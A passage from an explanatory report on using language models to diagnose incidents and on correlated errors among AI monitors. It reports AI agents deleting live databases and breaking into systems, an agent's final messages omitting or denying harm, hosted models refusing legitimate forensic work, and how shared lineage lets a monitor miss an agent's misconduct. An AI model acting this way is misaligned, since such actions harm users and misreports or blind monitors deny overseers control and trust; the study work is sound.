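| One call with a prepared evidence package | 60.4% | 74.4% | 82.2% |

Random guessing scored 5.5%. On three mid-priced models, these simple methods averaged 65% to 77%, while published agents that followed human-designed procedures averaged 16% to 53%. Sol took about 45 seconds per case when it wrote database queries. Raising the models' reasoning effort added two to four points and took up to four times as long.

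One case shows how a fixed procedure can miss the cause. A configuration fault cut off an inventory service, so the shopping-cart service that depended on it began to log errors. The inventory service logged no errors, but its traffic fell from about 1,450 requests a minute to none. One published agent, whose procedure did not include reading the logs, blamed the cart service. Another followed the chain of failing calls and stopped at the cart service. A statistical method looked for measurements that had risen, so it ranked the inventory service's request count second to last out of 373. The agent that wrote its own queries found messages showing that the inventory service was refusing the cart service's connections, checked the inventory service's traffic and identified it as the cause. Blaming the cart service is the same kind of mistake as blaming the database agent at step 4.

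With 90 cases, a score of 87% is compatible with a true accuracy between about 78% and 92%. The cases were also cleaner than many real incidents, because Bi and colleagues screened 542 and kept only 348 as eligible, rejecting those with several faults, an unsettled period beforehand or no detectable evidence of the fault.

Language models are also better at naming the component that caused a failure than at explaining how the failure spread. In *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), the best agents named the right component in about 79% to 90% of cases but were much worse at recovering the links between components. Most of the agents were also less accurate when the chain from cause to symptom was longer. An operator who only needs to know which service to restart may not care about the links, but they matter more to someone deciding what to change afterwards.

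### Asking the same question again

Bi and colleagues ran Luna and Sol three times on every case. Codex with Luna scored 62%, 69% and 76%, so a single run is a poor guide to a weaker model's accuracy. When the models could investigate freely, Luna was inconsistent on about a third of the cases, solving them in some runs but not in others, while Sol was inconsistent on only 7% to 8%.

Sol's consistency makes its errors harder to notice. Codex with Sol was wrong 13% of the time on average. Cases that it solved in only some of its three runs can account for at most about 5 of those 13 percentage points, so most of its errors came from cases that it got wrong every time. A person should look at any case where three runs of a strong model disagree, but runs that agree may all have made the same mistake.

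Small changes in wording can also change a model's advice. In *Bridging the First-Hour Gap*, Sleeba C and Nath (2026) asked DeepSeek five versions of a question that a police officer might ask at the scene of a cyberattack: should a computer with suspected ransomware be switched off immediately? DeepSeek advised switching it off in three answers and leaving it on in two. Two versions that differed only in whether the user wrote "I think" received opposite answers. Sleeba C and Nath think the computer should be left on, because switching it off may erase evidence and encryption keys from memory.

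The five answers are an illustration in a survey rather than a controlled test, so the effect of wording can't be separated from ordinary variation between runs. DeepSeek's answers may also reflect a real disagreement in official guidance. Some guidance recommends an immediate shutdown to stop ransomware spreading, while other guidance recommends disconnecting the computer from the network first. Still, an officer who asked only once would have received a confident answer that didn't mention the disagreement.

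Jajodia and colleagues set GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to make their output as repeatable as possible, but both models still varied across three runs. They sometimes chose different commands for similar questions, and one wrong command could change the final answer. An operator can check whether wording affects its own tool by repeating and rewording its questions, as Rabanser and colleagues do when they test agents. If the answers differ more between rewordings than between repeats, the wording is affecting the advice. Opposite questions, such as "Is it safe?" and "Is it unsafe?", are useful because a model that tends to say yes will contradict itself.

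### Finding the faulty step in an agent's trace

When a team of agents fails at a task, identifying the cause means naming the agent and the step responsible. Researchers usually look for the earliest step whose error caused the task to fail. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) separates agent accuracy, the share of answers that name the right agent, from step accuracy, the share that name the exact step. If the planner had made the decisive error at step 1 of the five-step trace, an analyst that blamed the planner at step 3 would have named the right agent but the wrong step.

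Much of this research uses Who&When, a collection of 184 failed traces. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) notes that all of them come from systems built on GPT-4o, so they show how older agents failed. They remain difficult to analyse. In October 2026, *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that every method it tested was markedly less accurate at identifying the step that caused a failure than the agent responsible. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) reports that, with a small language model, many answers on the harder part of the collection were more than 30 steps away from the correct step.

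Long logs are part of the problem because irrelevant text makes it harder for a model to find the decisive step. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) reports that a lightweight method that generates no text located steps more accurately than language models did, and took 79% less time than the fastest of them. Language models can still be useful for the task because an investigator also needs an explanation, but an operator could use a lightweight method to choose which steps a model and a person should read first.

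Who&When Pro provides many more cases with known causes. Each case started as a successful run with one error inserted, and was kept only if the error made the run fail. *ReCast* (2026) describes the result as 12,326 failed traces in which the inserted error is known to have caused the failure. This test is a much firmer basis for a label than a person's opinion after reading a trace.

Inserted errors can leave clues to their location. In one part of Who&When Pro, inserting the error also removed the agent's reasoning from all later steps. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that choosing the last step with any reasoning located the error 99.7% of the time. On another benchmark, which mixed inserted and natural errors, a simple classifier tied with GPT-4.1. The classifier did better than GPT-4.1 on the inserted errors and worse on the natural ones, so the tie depended on the mix.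 Results on natural errors are a better guide to performance on real incidents.

Some failures can reasonably be blamed on more than one step. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some traces in Who&When Pro have several acceptable answers, and it also counts answers within one or three steps of the labelled one. Other failures have no faulty step. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* examined 100 failures of tool-using agents and removed 12 because the agent's behaviour had not caused them. A model that must always name a step would get all 12 wrong, so investigators should let it answer that the agent's behaviour was not the cause.

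### Why plausible explanations score well

A wrong diagnosis can consist almost entirely of true statements. In the inventory case, an analyst could write that the shopping cart's error rate rose sharply, quote its error messages and wrongly conclude that the cart had failed. A judge who reads only this explanation will find it clear, relevant and supported by real records, but it omits the inventory's falling traffic, which is evidence against it.

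Language models can also mistake the largest change in the data for the cause. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (2026) describes an agent that found the right period in a telecoms outage but blamed a counter of network errors because it had jumped the most, when the jump was a symptom of a fault elsewhere. A language model used to judge that explanation may make the same mistake.

Sleeba C and Nath describe security tools whose evaluators used language models to judge whether answers were relevant and grounded, meaning that the available text supported them. An answer can meet both criteria and still name the wrong cause. In *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026), engineers at the company Westermo received reports by language-model agents on failed software tests. The engineers found the models' confidence values difficult to interpret, and plausible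 but incorrect conclusions could misdirect an investigation. However, the engineers valued relevant log evidence even when they rejected the proposed cause. A useful report would therefore present its evidence first and describe the cause as a hypothesis.

When a model's answer is scored against a known cause, good writing doesn't raise the score. But the model can still reach the right answer without using the evidence, by guessing or taking a shortcut, as with the missing reasoning in Who&When Pro. Scoring the links between cause and symptom is stricter because the model has to show how the fault produced each later failure.

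In a real incident, investigators have no known answer to check the analyst's explanation against. They can instead ask the analyst for a record that would look different if a rival explanation were true. For instance, if the cart service had failed by itself, the logs would not show the inventory service refusing its connections. Investigators can also remove the suspected cause and see whether the harm stops.

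### Testing a cause by replication

Wang, Alam and colleagues used this approach to test public reports of agent incidents in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026). Their system, ROGUE-AI, rebuilds each reported incident offline in two versions. One contains the hazard reported as the cause. The other, called the matched control, is meant to be identical except that it lacks that hazard.

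In one of the incidents, in July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody was supposed to make changes. According to the report, this happened because development work and the live site shared a database. In ROGUE-AI's version, a user asks an agent to fix a bug in a demonstration app. Running the app's tests, a normal way to check the fix, wipes 1,206 records from the live database. In the control, the same tests use a temporary database. Current models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions.

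The effect of a hazard on a particular model is the difference between two probabilities:

effect = P(harm, with the hazard) − P(harm, without the hazard)

The researchers set the hazard themselves and keep everything else the same, so the difference in harm is evidence that the hazard caused it. A catalogue of incidents can't provide this comparison. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected 487 records of agent-related events in *The Agent Incident Registry*, but they note that the records include no matching systems from which to estimate causal effects.

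ROGUE-AI uses language models to find reports and build the replications, so those models could introduce errors. To limit such errors, ROGUE-AI requires that a scripted reckless agent cause the harm in the incident version but not in the control. A model from a different developer also checks that ordinary work would lead an agent to the hazard. After each session, ordinary code inspects the files, databases and network records to decide whether harm occurred. The agent's own account doesn't count because it can be unreliable. Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

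Wang and colleagues built 108 replications of 96 incidents and ran five models on them, usually three times per version. The models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% without it. The results for individual replications were more mixed:

| Result in the main runs | Replications |
|---|---|
| Supported: significantly more harm with the hazard | 32 |
| Suggestive: some harm, but too little for a firm result | 23 |
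| Not reproduced: no harm with the hazard | 51 |
| No usable control | 2 |

The study's summary gives a much higher success rate, 89%, because it counts a replication as successful if any model caused the harm at least once. That includes 23 replications that only older or weaker models reproduced and 16 that worked in later rounds, for example after the researchers gave the agent more turns or restored a missing product detail. The 89% shows that the reported harm is usually possible. The 32 supported replications, or 30%, are a better measure of whether current models cause the harm because of the blamed hazard. Five of those are uncertain because the control differed from the incident version in more than the hazard.

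Failing to reproduce an incident is only weak evidence that the report is wrong, because 15 sessions without harm are compatible with harm occurring in up to about 20% of sessions. Attempts to reproduce twelve incidents all failed, mostly because the reports left out the conversation and tool results that led to the harmful step.

The outcome can also depend on which model builds the replication. A second model rebuilt 11 incidents from their records without seeing the first replications, and the two versions agreed on whether the incident recurred for only six of them. Each version had about three sessions, so some of this disagreement could be due to chance. Few reports name the model that was running, so even a successful replication shows only that the hazard can cause such harm today, not that it caused the original incident.

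The replication of the July attack on Hugging Face covers only the agents' first step, when they began to coordinate. It used 70 Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, half of which could not finish their task because another agent held the key they needed. When a configuration file listed a shared message board, 11 of those 35 agents posted requests for help. When the file listed a read-only server instead, none of the 70 agents posted. This is good evidence that an available message board can lead agents to start coordinating. The replication does not explain why agents later broke into another company, because the researchers could not safely rebuild that step offline.

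Replication can also test what would have prevented the harm. The researchers took the replications in which each model most often caused harm and changed one thing at a time. When a warning after every tool result stated the hazard and its consequence, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 1 of 40 sessions, and the other models did so in up to 62%. With an irrelevant note of the same length, the rates stayed between 83% and 98%, so the warning worked because of its content. When the user's message repeated the rule, the rates were still 67% to 80%. An analyst that recommended only repeating the rule would therefore be recommending a poor fix.

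### How far the results apply to AI failures

Results from outages and cyberattacks apply best to the conventional parts of an AI incident, such as which server failed, which credential the agent used and when the activity began. The tests are somewhat optimistic even for these parts. Jajodia and colleagues, for example, assumed that the evidence was intact, but an agent may have falsified its own trace.

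The results are a weaker guide when investigators want to know why an agent made a choice, because an agent may act differently each time, unlike a broken network setting. Investigators therefore have to compare how often the harm occurs with and without the suspected cause. To show reliably that removing the cause cuts harm from 10% of runs to 1%, they would need about 100 runs of each version. That is practical for a session of a dozen steps, but hardly for a repeat of the July attack, which involved 1,200 agents working over several days.

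Restarting a session from just before the first harmful action takes less computation than rerunning all of it. Wang and colleagues did this with 208 harmful sessions, letting the same model choose its next action five more times in each. Only 14 of the harmful actions were slips that the model seldom or never repeated. The randomness of language models may therefore be less of an obstacle than it appears, provided that investigators have the same model and everything it had read up to that point. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that the TraceElephant collection of traces saves what the agent saw at every step. Operators could keep the same record for their own agents. That record would not have been enough in July, because the outside investigators had no access to the research model.

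The restarts also showed that naming a single cause is often too simple. The researchers repeated each choice with one thing changed, such as removing pressure from the task or adding a warning. At least one change halved the harm in 118 of the 208 sessions, and two or more changes each did so in 62 of those. An analyst that gave only one cause for each of those 62 could be right and still overlook another change that would have halved the harm. In another 42 sessions, the model kept choosing the harmful action even when a warning described the hazard just before the choice.

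Evidence that language models can diagnose faults doesn't show that they can repair them. In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on models that help run networks and computer systems. They found fairly strong evidence for models that read data and diagnose faults, but much less for models that change the systems themselves.

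## When the analysing model refuses or is unavailable

Even an accurate language model can't help investigators if it refuses the work. In July 2026, hosted models, which run on a provider's computers, refused much of Hugging Face's forensic work. Investigators can also lose access to a model partway through an incident if its provider or a government withdraws it.

### Why an incident log looks like an attack

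Suppose the company whose agent copied the customer table asks a hosted model to explain the agent's trace. The request would contain the command that copied the data and the credential the agent used. After a serious break-in, it would also contain exploit code and command-and-control messages, which attackers use to direct compromised machines. Providers train safety classifiers to block requests for help with this kind of material.

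The question that comes with the log often doesn't settle the matter. "Why did this command fail?" is a natural question for an investigator who wants to know whether the attacker got in, and also for an attacker who is still trying. In terms of odds:

odds of an attacker, given the text = odds before reading it × P(text | attacker) / P(text | defender)

If attackers and defenders are equally likely to send a particular request, its text provides no information about who sent it. Suppose 95 of every 100 people who ask about a certain exploit are defenders. If their requests are all identical, a classifier that reads only the text has to treat all 100 the same way. To tell defenders from attackers, the provider needs other information, such as who owns the account.

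The refusal may come from a separate classifier or from the model itself, which its developer has trained to decline some requests. A provider can switch off a classifier for one trusted customer, but a trained refusal is part of the model that every customer uses.

Refusals also tend to affect the most important evidence. If code splits 17,000 events into 170 chunks and the model refuses 5% of them, eight or nine chunks go unread. These will probably be the ones with exploit code, which may show how the attacker got in. If the software skips them without recording the refusals, the resulting timeline will look complete. Some attackers now try to cause such gaps. WeLiveSecurity describes malware designed to make an AI scanner refuse to finish its inspection.

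A provider may substitute a weaker model instead of refusing. According to TechRadar, Claude Fable 5 sends cybersecurity questions to an older, less capable model. The investigator still gets an answer, but any accuracy she has measured for Fable 5 does not apply to that answer.

### The blocked requests at Hugging Face

Hugging Face began its log analysis with leading models through commercial APIs. The requests contained large volumes of real attack commands, exploit code and command-and-control material, and the providers' safeguards blocked them.

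The company's first disclosure did not name the models. Its technical report of 27 July identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. According to noze's summary of the report, the safeguards treated analysing an exploit the same as launching one.

The technical report says the models "refused a large part of that work", which suggests that they did some of it. The first disclosure said only that using them "did not work". Neither phrase gives a refusal rate. Hugging Face's business is built around open models, so it has a commercial interest in this account. OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face was already using its own open-source models when the two companies' teams made contact, but this doesn't independently confirm why it was using them.

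Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. The model decoded the attackers' hidden messages and helped build an interface for analysing their actions. According to noze, a simple search of the logs had found only 25% of the secrets, such as passwords and access keys, that decoding recovered. With a model that refused to decode the messages, Hugging Face would have left the rest off its list of credentials to replace.

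Running the model privately also kept the attackers' data, and the credentials in it, inside the company. With a hosted model, staff would have had to remove every working credential from the logs first or accept that another company would hold copies of them. Credentials are difficult to remove when attackers have encoded them, because a script has to recognise a credential to delete it.

### What a private model costs

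GLM-5.2 has about 753 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). At 16 bits each, they would fill about 1.5 terabytes of memory. Hugging Face used a quantised version, which stores the parameters less precisely to save space. At 4 bits each, they need about 380 gigabytes, plus room for the text being analysed. A commenter on Hugging Face's disclosure claimed that four small "Spark" computers could run the model, but did not say how fast.

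Hugging Face already had suitable hardware and staff who work with models every day. Most companies would have to buy or rent machines, install the model and connect it to their logs. They would also need to keep it separate from the systems under attack. Hugging Face had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure, and a privately hosted model running on that part would have been no use.

Z.ai also sells access to GLM-5.2 through an API, which Tom's Hardware calls the most practical way to use the model. It costs about $1.40 per million input tokens, compared with $10 for Fable 5. But using the API would mean sending the logs to Z.ai, which would lose much of the benefit of a private model.

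An open-weight model is also likely to be weaker. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that recent open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. GLM-5.2 was the strongest open-weight model tested:

| Test | Closed model with similar results | Lag | Cost: GLM-5.2 / closed model |
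|---|---|---|---|
| 70 short tasks, including reverse engineering and cryptography | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | $6.12 / $15.17 per task that both solved reliably |
| Long attacks on simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months | About $46 / $85 per run |

None of these tests measured log reconstruction. The short tasks are probably the better guide to whether a model can decode malware. In one long test, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. Poor planning would be a serious weakness in a model that directs a whole investigation, but it would matter less if people gave the model short, separate questions.

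A lag measured in months can also hide a large difference in ability. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI had measured, and GLM-5.2 did not match them when it came out in June. The Decoder reports that in a later test by the British and American institutes, Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin.

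A stronger model can be the worse choice if it refuses too much. Suppose a hosted model correctly analyses 90% of the log chunks it accepts, while a private model accepts every chunk and correctly analyses 80%. The hosted model correctly analyses more of the log only if it refuses less than about 11% of the chunks (1 − 0.8/0.9). If it refuses 30%, it correctly analyses only 63% of the log. Sending just the refused chunks to the private model raises the total to 87%, assuming those chunks are no harder than the rest. The operator would still have to remove credentials from every chunk before sending it to the hosted model.

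### How often models refuse defenders

To make that comparison for a real model, an operator needs to know its refusal rate on defensive work. OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* gives an informal count from more than 1,000 Claude and Codex sessions, recovered from an attacker who had breached at least 14 companies. Claude blocked nine requests for violating its policy, and Codex blocked one. The researchers also ran into several blocks while using Claude to build a tool for reading the logs.

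The attacker was therefore blocked in at most about 1% of sessions. The researchers don't report how many sessions they needed to build their tool, so we can't calculate a comparable rate for them. The attacker also used older models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, which may have had looser safeguards. A practitioner told SC Media that newer models block legitimate analysis more often.

According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*, the attacker was blocked mostly for asking how to make money from the stolen data. Such questions reveal the user's purpose far better than the exploit code does, and blocking them hinders defenders little.

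A controlled test would give a model the same malicious files with a range of defensive questions and count the refusals. It would then repeat this with offensive questions, because a model that never refuses would also score perfectly on the defensive ones. An operator can run the defensive part of the test on its own provider's model. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends testing any commercial model on real malicious material before an incident. Even if the model accepts all 100 independent test requests, its true refusal rate could be as high as about 3%. The provider can also change its safeguards at any time after the test.

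### Verified access for defenders

Providers can address refusals by finding out who their customers are and loosening restrictions for those who defend systems. SC Media names OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Project Glasswing as programmes that offer defenders special access.

In the earlier example, 5 of every 100 people asking about an exploit were attackers. If a provider's checks approved 90 of the 95 defenders and one of the five attackers, attackers would make up about 1% of the approved group. A classifier that reads only the requests could not achieve this when attackers and defenders send identical ones.

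However, someone other than the owner may be using an account the provider has approved. The attacker in the OALABS case was running a copy of Claude taken from a software developer's compromised server. An agent that stole an investigator's credentials might likewise gain the investigator's privileges. Stolen credentials are most likely to be circulating just after a break-in, when defenders most need the access.

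Approval also takes time, so a company that applies after a break-in has to wait while the attacker keeps working. Rob T. Lee writes for SANS that "an exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." This is a strong argument against applying during an emergency, but a weaker one when a company got approval months earlier and has tested the model on real logs. Even an approved customer has to send its data to the provider, and loses the model if the provider withdraws it.

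### Losing the model during an incident

Defenders can lose access to a model for reasons unrelated to them. In June 2026, the Trump administration used export controls to block distribution of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in response to reports that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards on hacking (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Hugging Face was able to try Fable in July, so the block was either temporary or partial, but it still restricted a model that defenders used.

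The provider may also suspend the defender's account, because uploading thousands of attack commands looks like misuse. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that defenders can't risk having their accounts flagged during an incident. He did not say this had happened to Hugging Face.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it was pausing training, evaluation and inference with tool use, defined broadly, for its most capable models. Inference means running a trained model, so the wording could cover using one to search logs. It is unclear whether OpenAI exempted defensive work. The sentence announcing the pause included no such exemption, but it didn't mention customers either, and press reports described the pause mainly as a halt to training.

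If a pause on tool use did reach customers, the model could still read evidence that people gave it but could not search for more. In the outage tests by Bi and colleagues, GPT-6.1 Sol was about 13 percentage points less accurate when it worked from a prepared package of evidence than when it searched freely. An operator that already has ordinary code to prepare such packages would therefore keep much of the model's accuracy.

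Providers are more likely to suspend a model during an AI incident than at other times, because switching off a misbehaving model is the obvious first response. OpenAI did this to its research model in July. If a provider suspends a public model, every customer who uses it to analyse incidents loses it at once, including those investigating a different incident.

A second hosted model protects against the first one refusing or being unavailable only if it comes from a different provider. Both models that Forlini names in the Hugging Face case came from Anthropic, and both refused. AISI lists dependability among the benefits of open-weight models, since a provider can't change or withdraw a copy that someone is already running. A government can still forbid its use, and according to TechRadar, the US government was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models at the time of the July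 incident.

### Whether looser refusals would help attackers

David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, argued after the July attack that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue. Hugging Face, however, wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

Attackers also like hosted models. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) describes a study by Cisco's Talos group of records that hackers had accidentally exposed. Hackers of all skill levels used mostly closed models and easily got past the safeguards. This doesn't establish that the safeguards achieve little and mainly get in defenders' way, because the records come from people who kept using the models, and we can't tell from them how many others gave up after a refusal. If attackers choose closed models because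 those models are more capable, removing the remaining safeguards could also help attackers considerably.

A provider that hosts a model can also watch for misuse and stop it. Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent against about thirty targets, and believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned the group's accounts and notified affected organisations. Nobody can monitor or stop misuse in this way when an attacker runs an open-weight model on their own machines, and AISI warns that releasing a highly capable open-weight model creates a permanent risk of misuse.

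A defender who downloads GLM-5.2 adds almost nothing to that risk, since attackers can already download it. Loosening a hosted model's restrictions for everyone would add more. Verified access is easier to justify because it removes obstacles for a smaller group, which the provider continues to monitor.

### Preparing a fallback

The proposed remedies address different problems:

| Remedy | Refused requests | Suspended model | Credentials leaving the company |
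|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check during the incident | Helps after a delay | No help | No help |
| Approval before the incident | Helps, if tested on real logs | No help | No help |
| Second hosted provider | May help | Helps | Sends data to another company |
| Vetted private model | Usually helps | Helps | Prevents it, if the model is isolated |

For a company that can afford one, a private model is the fallback that works in the most situations, and Hugging Face recommends having one vetted and ready. Vetting has to test for refusals, because open-weight models can refuse too. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally declined tasks, mainly in reverse engineering. The operator should also test the model on old incidents with known answers, using the same quantised version and hardware as in an emergency. Cutting off the model's internet access limits what it can leak but does not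 remove any bias or backdoor that its developer built in.

A smaller company might reasonably arrange advance approval from one provider, an account with another, and a rented machine on which it has already tested an open-weight model. It can rehearse by disabling the main account without warning and timing how long staff take to produce a correct timeline with the replacement. If that takes a day, staff will have to handle the first day of a real incident by hand.

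## Shared model lineage and errors made in common

Investigators who switch to another model gain little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Wijk and colleagues investigated the July attack using AI analysts that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents under investigation. If Sol doesn't recognise some kind of misconduct, a Sol agent could commit it and a Sol analyst could overlook it for the same reason.

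A common-cause failure occurs when two tools fail for the same reason. A shared model is the obvious cause, but two tools can also fail together because they read the same misleading log, follow the same vague instructions or face a case that nearly everyone finds difficult. Replacing one of the models does not remove those other causes.

### How two tools can be related

Developers usually train a base model on a huge body of text and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. They can also distil one model from another by training a "student" to imitate a "teacher". A defensive tool can therefore be related to the system it examines in several ways:

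| Relation | What both may have | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | Nearly every weakness | The monitor accepts the excuse that convinced the agent |
| Same base model, different fine-tuning | Gaps and habits from the base model's training | Both misread the same obscure command |
| One distilled from the other | The teacher's mistakes and preferences | A student of a lenient teacher is lenient too |
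| Overlapping training data | Errors that are common in that data | Both rely on the same outdated security advice |
| Same vendor and safeguards | Refusal rules, filters and hosting | Both refuse the same log or go offline together |

Two tools can both become unusable because they share a vendor, even if their judgement differs, which is why Hugging Face had to turn to an unrelated model in July. But related models don't always share a fault. Of the three Claude models in Anthropic's main incidents, two continued attacking real systems and one stopped.

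### The probability that both tools miss

Suppose two detectors examine every case, and each misses a share p of real incidents. Let r be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they miss independently and 1 if they always miss the same incidents. Then:

P(both miss) = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

The term p² is the overlap expected by chance, and the rest is the extra overlap from shared weaknesses. With p at 10%:

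| Correlation r | Both miss | Share of one tool's misses that the other catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 0.9 | 9.1% | 9% |

A company that assumed two detectors' errors were independent would expect the second detector to cut its misses from 10% to 1%. If the errors had a correlation of 0.9, the second detector would cut misses only to 9.1%.

The same formula applies to false alarms. In the earlier example of an analyst checking a detector's alarms, precision rose to nearly 90% because only about one of 100 false alarms survived. If the two tools' false alarms have a correlation of 0.5, about 50 survive and precision is about 14%.

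For misses, the formula applies only when both tools examine every case, which is not true of a layered detector.

### Independently written programs

Engineers tested the assumption of independence long before language models existed. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority's output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes an experiment in which students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile.

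The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and every program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests. A program failed a test if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from those of a carefully checked reference program. The programs were very reliable, and 23 of them passed more than 99.9% of the tests. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. Two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those.

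In the preliminary analysis, every common fault affected programs from both universities, so a shared university did not explain the common faults. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers when the computer's precision is limited. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They also stress that they tested only one problem and that their result doesn't make N-version programming useless.

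*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Five agent systems, using 23 models in total, wrote 69 programs in three programming languages, and 48 of the programs passed the first tests. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the million test cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Of the 158 pairs of failing programs from different agent systems, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was to compute the circle that passes through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them.

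Majority voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. However, one very bad program had caused more than half of all the failures, and the other two programs in a group usually outvoted it. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs. Voting removes faults unique to one program much more effectively than faults that most of the programs share, and the same is probably true of adding a second detector.

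### Errors shared across model families

Language models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models chose at random among the three wrong options. On another, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% for random choice.

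Being made by the same company raised two models' agreement by only 2.2 percentage points on the smaller leaderboard and 6.6 on the larger one. Accuracy had a larger effect than company on the smaller leaderboard, where raising one model's accuracy by one standard deviation raised agreement by about 5.5 points. More accurate models therefore tend to share more of their remaining errors, even when different companies make the models.

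Simple agreement is a poor measure of this, because two accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure called CAPA, which corrects for it:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The researchers calculate two models' observed agreement on a multiple-choice question by multiplying the probabilities that the models give to each option and adding up the products. They then average over all questions. Chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach if each spread its errors evenly over the wrong options. For two models with 90% accuracy on ten-option questions, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 / 9, or about 81%. If the models agree on 87% of questions, their similarity is about 0.31.

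Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy. This is a correlation from multiple-choice tests, so it doesn't explain why more accurate models are more alike or show that they are equally alike when they read incident logs.

Later studies confirm that a second copy of the same model adds almost nothing as a check. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on four tasks, including code review and fact checking. When they ran one model several times, the median error correlation was 1.00. For open-weight models from different families, the average was about 0.6.

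These are latent correlations, which relate the hidden scores behind the yes-or-no votes, and they are not the r in the joint miss formula. If two detectors each miss 10% of incidents, a latent correlation of 0.6 corresponds to an r of about 0.32, and about 3.9% of incidents get past both detectors.

Li and Hai also calculate how much a very large committee could help if it took a majority vote. With ρ for the latent correlation, a for each member's accuracy and Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the error rate can't fall below:

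Φ(−Φ⁻¹(a) / √ρ)

If each model is 90% accurate and the latent correlation between models is 0.6, the error rate of their combined answer approaches a limit of about 4.9% as more models are added. A thousand such models would therefore have roughly half the error rate of one.

In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) varied the pairing of models across 18,000 two-agent tasks. When both agents ran on the same model, they failed together on 90% of the tasks where either failed. Using two different models reduced this overlap significantly, but choosing the second model from another vendor made no further detectable difference. One agent handed its work to the other, so some shared failures may be a single mistake that the second agent passed on, though that can't easily explain why the overlap fell when the agents ran on different models.

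It is less clear how much sharing a family matters when two models are different. Li and Hai found no clear family effect after adjusting for capability and task. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) reports that pairs of models with the same pre-training lineage agreed on 42.0% of shared errors, while unrelated pairs agreed on 43.9%. But that comparison used only 36 pairs, probably too few to detect an effect as small as the 2 to 7 points Kim and colleagues found.

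Averages also obscure how often very closely related models make the same errors. Kim and colleagues found that two Llama models, one apparently built on the other's language model, gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. Operators should probably focus first on avoiding the same model and its near copies, and worry less about whether two quite different models come from the same company.

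### Judges that favour familiar answers

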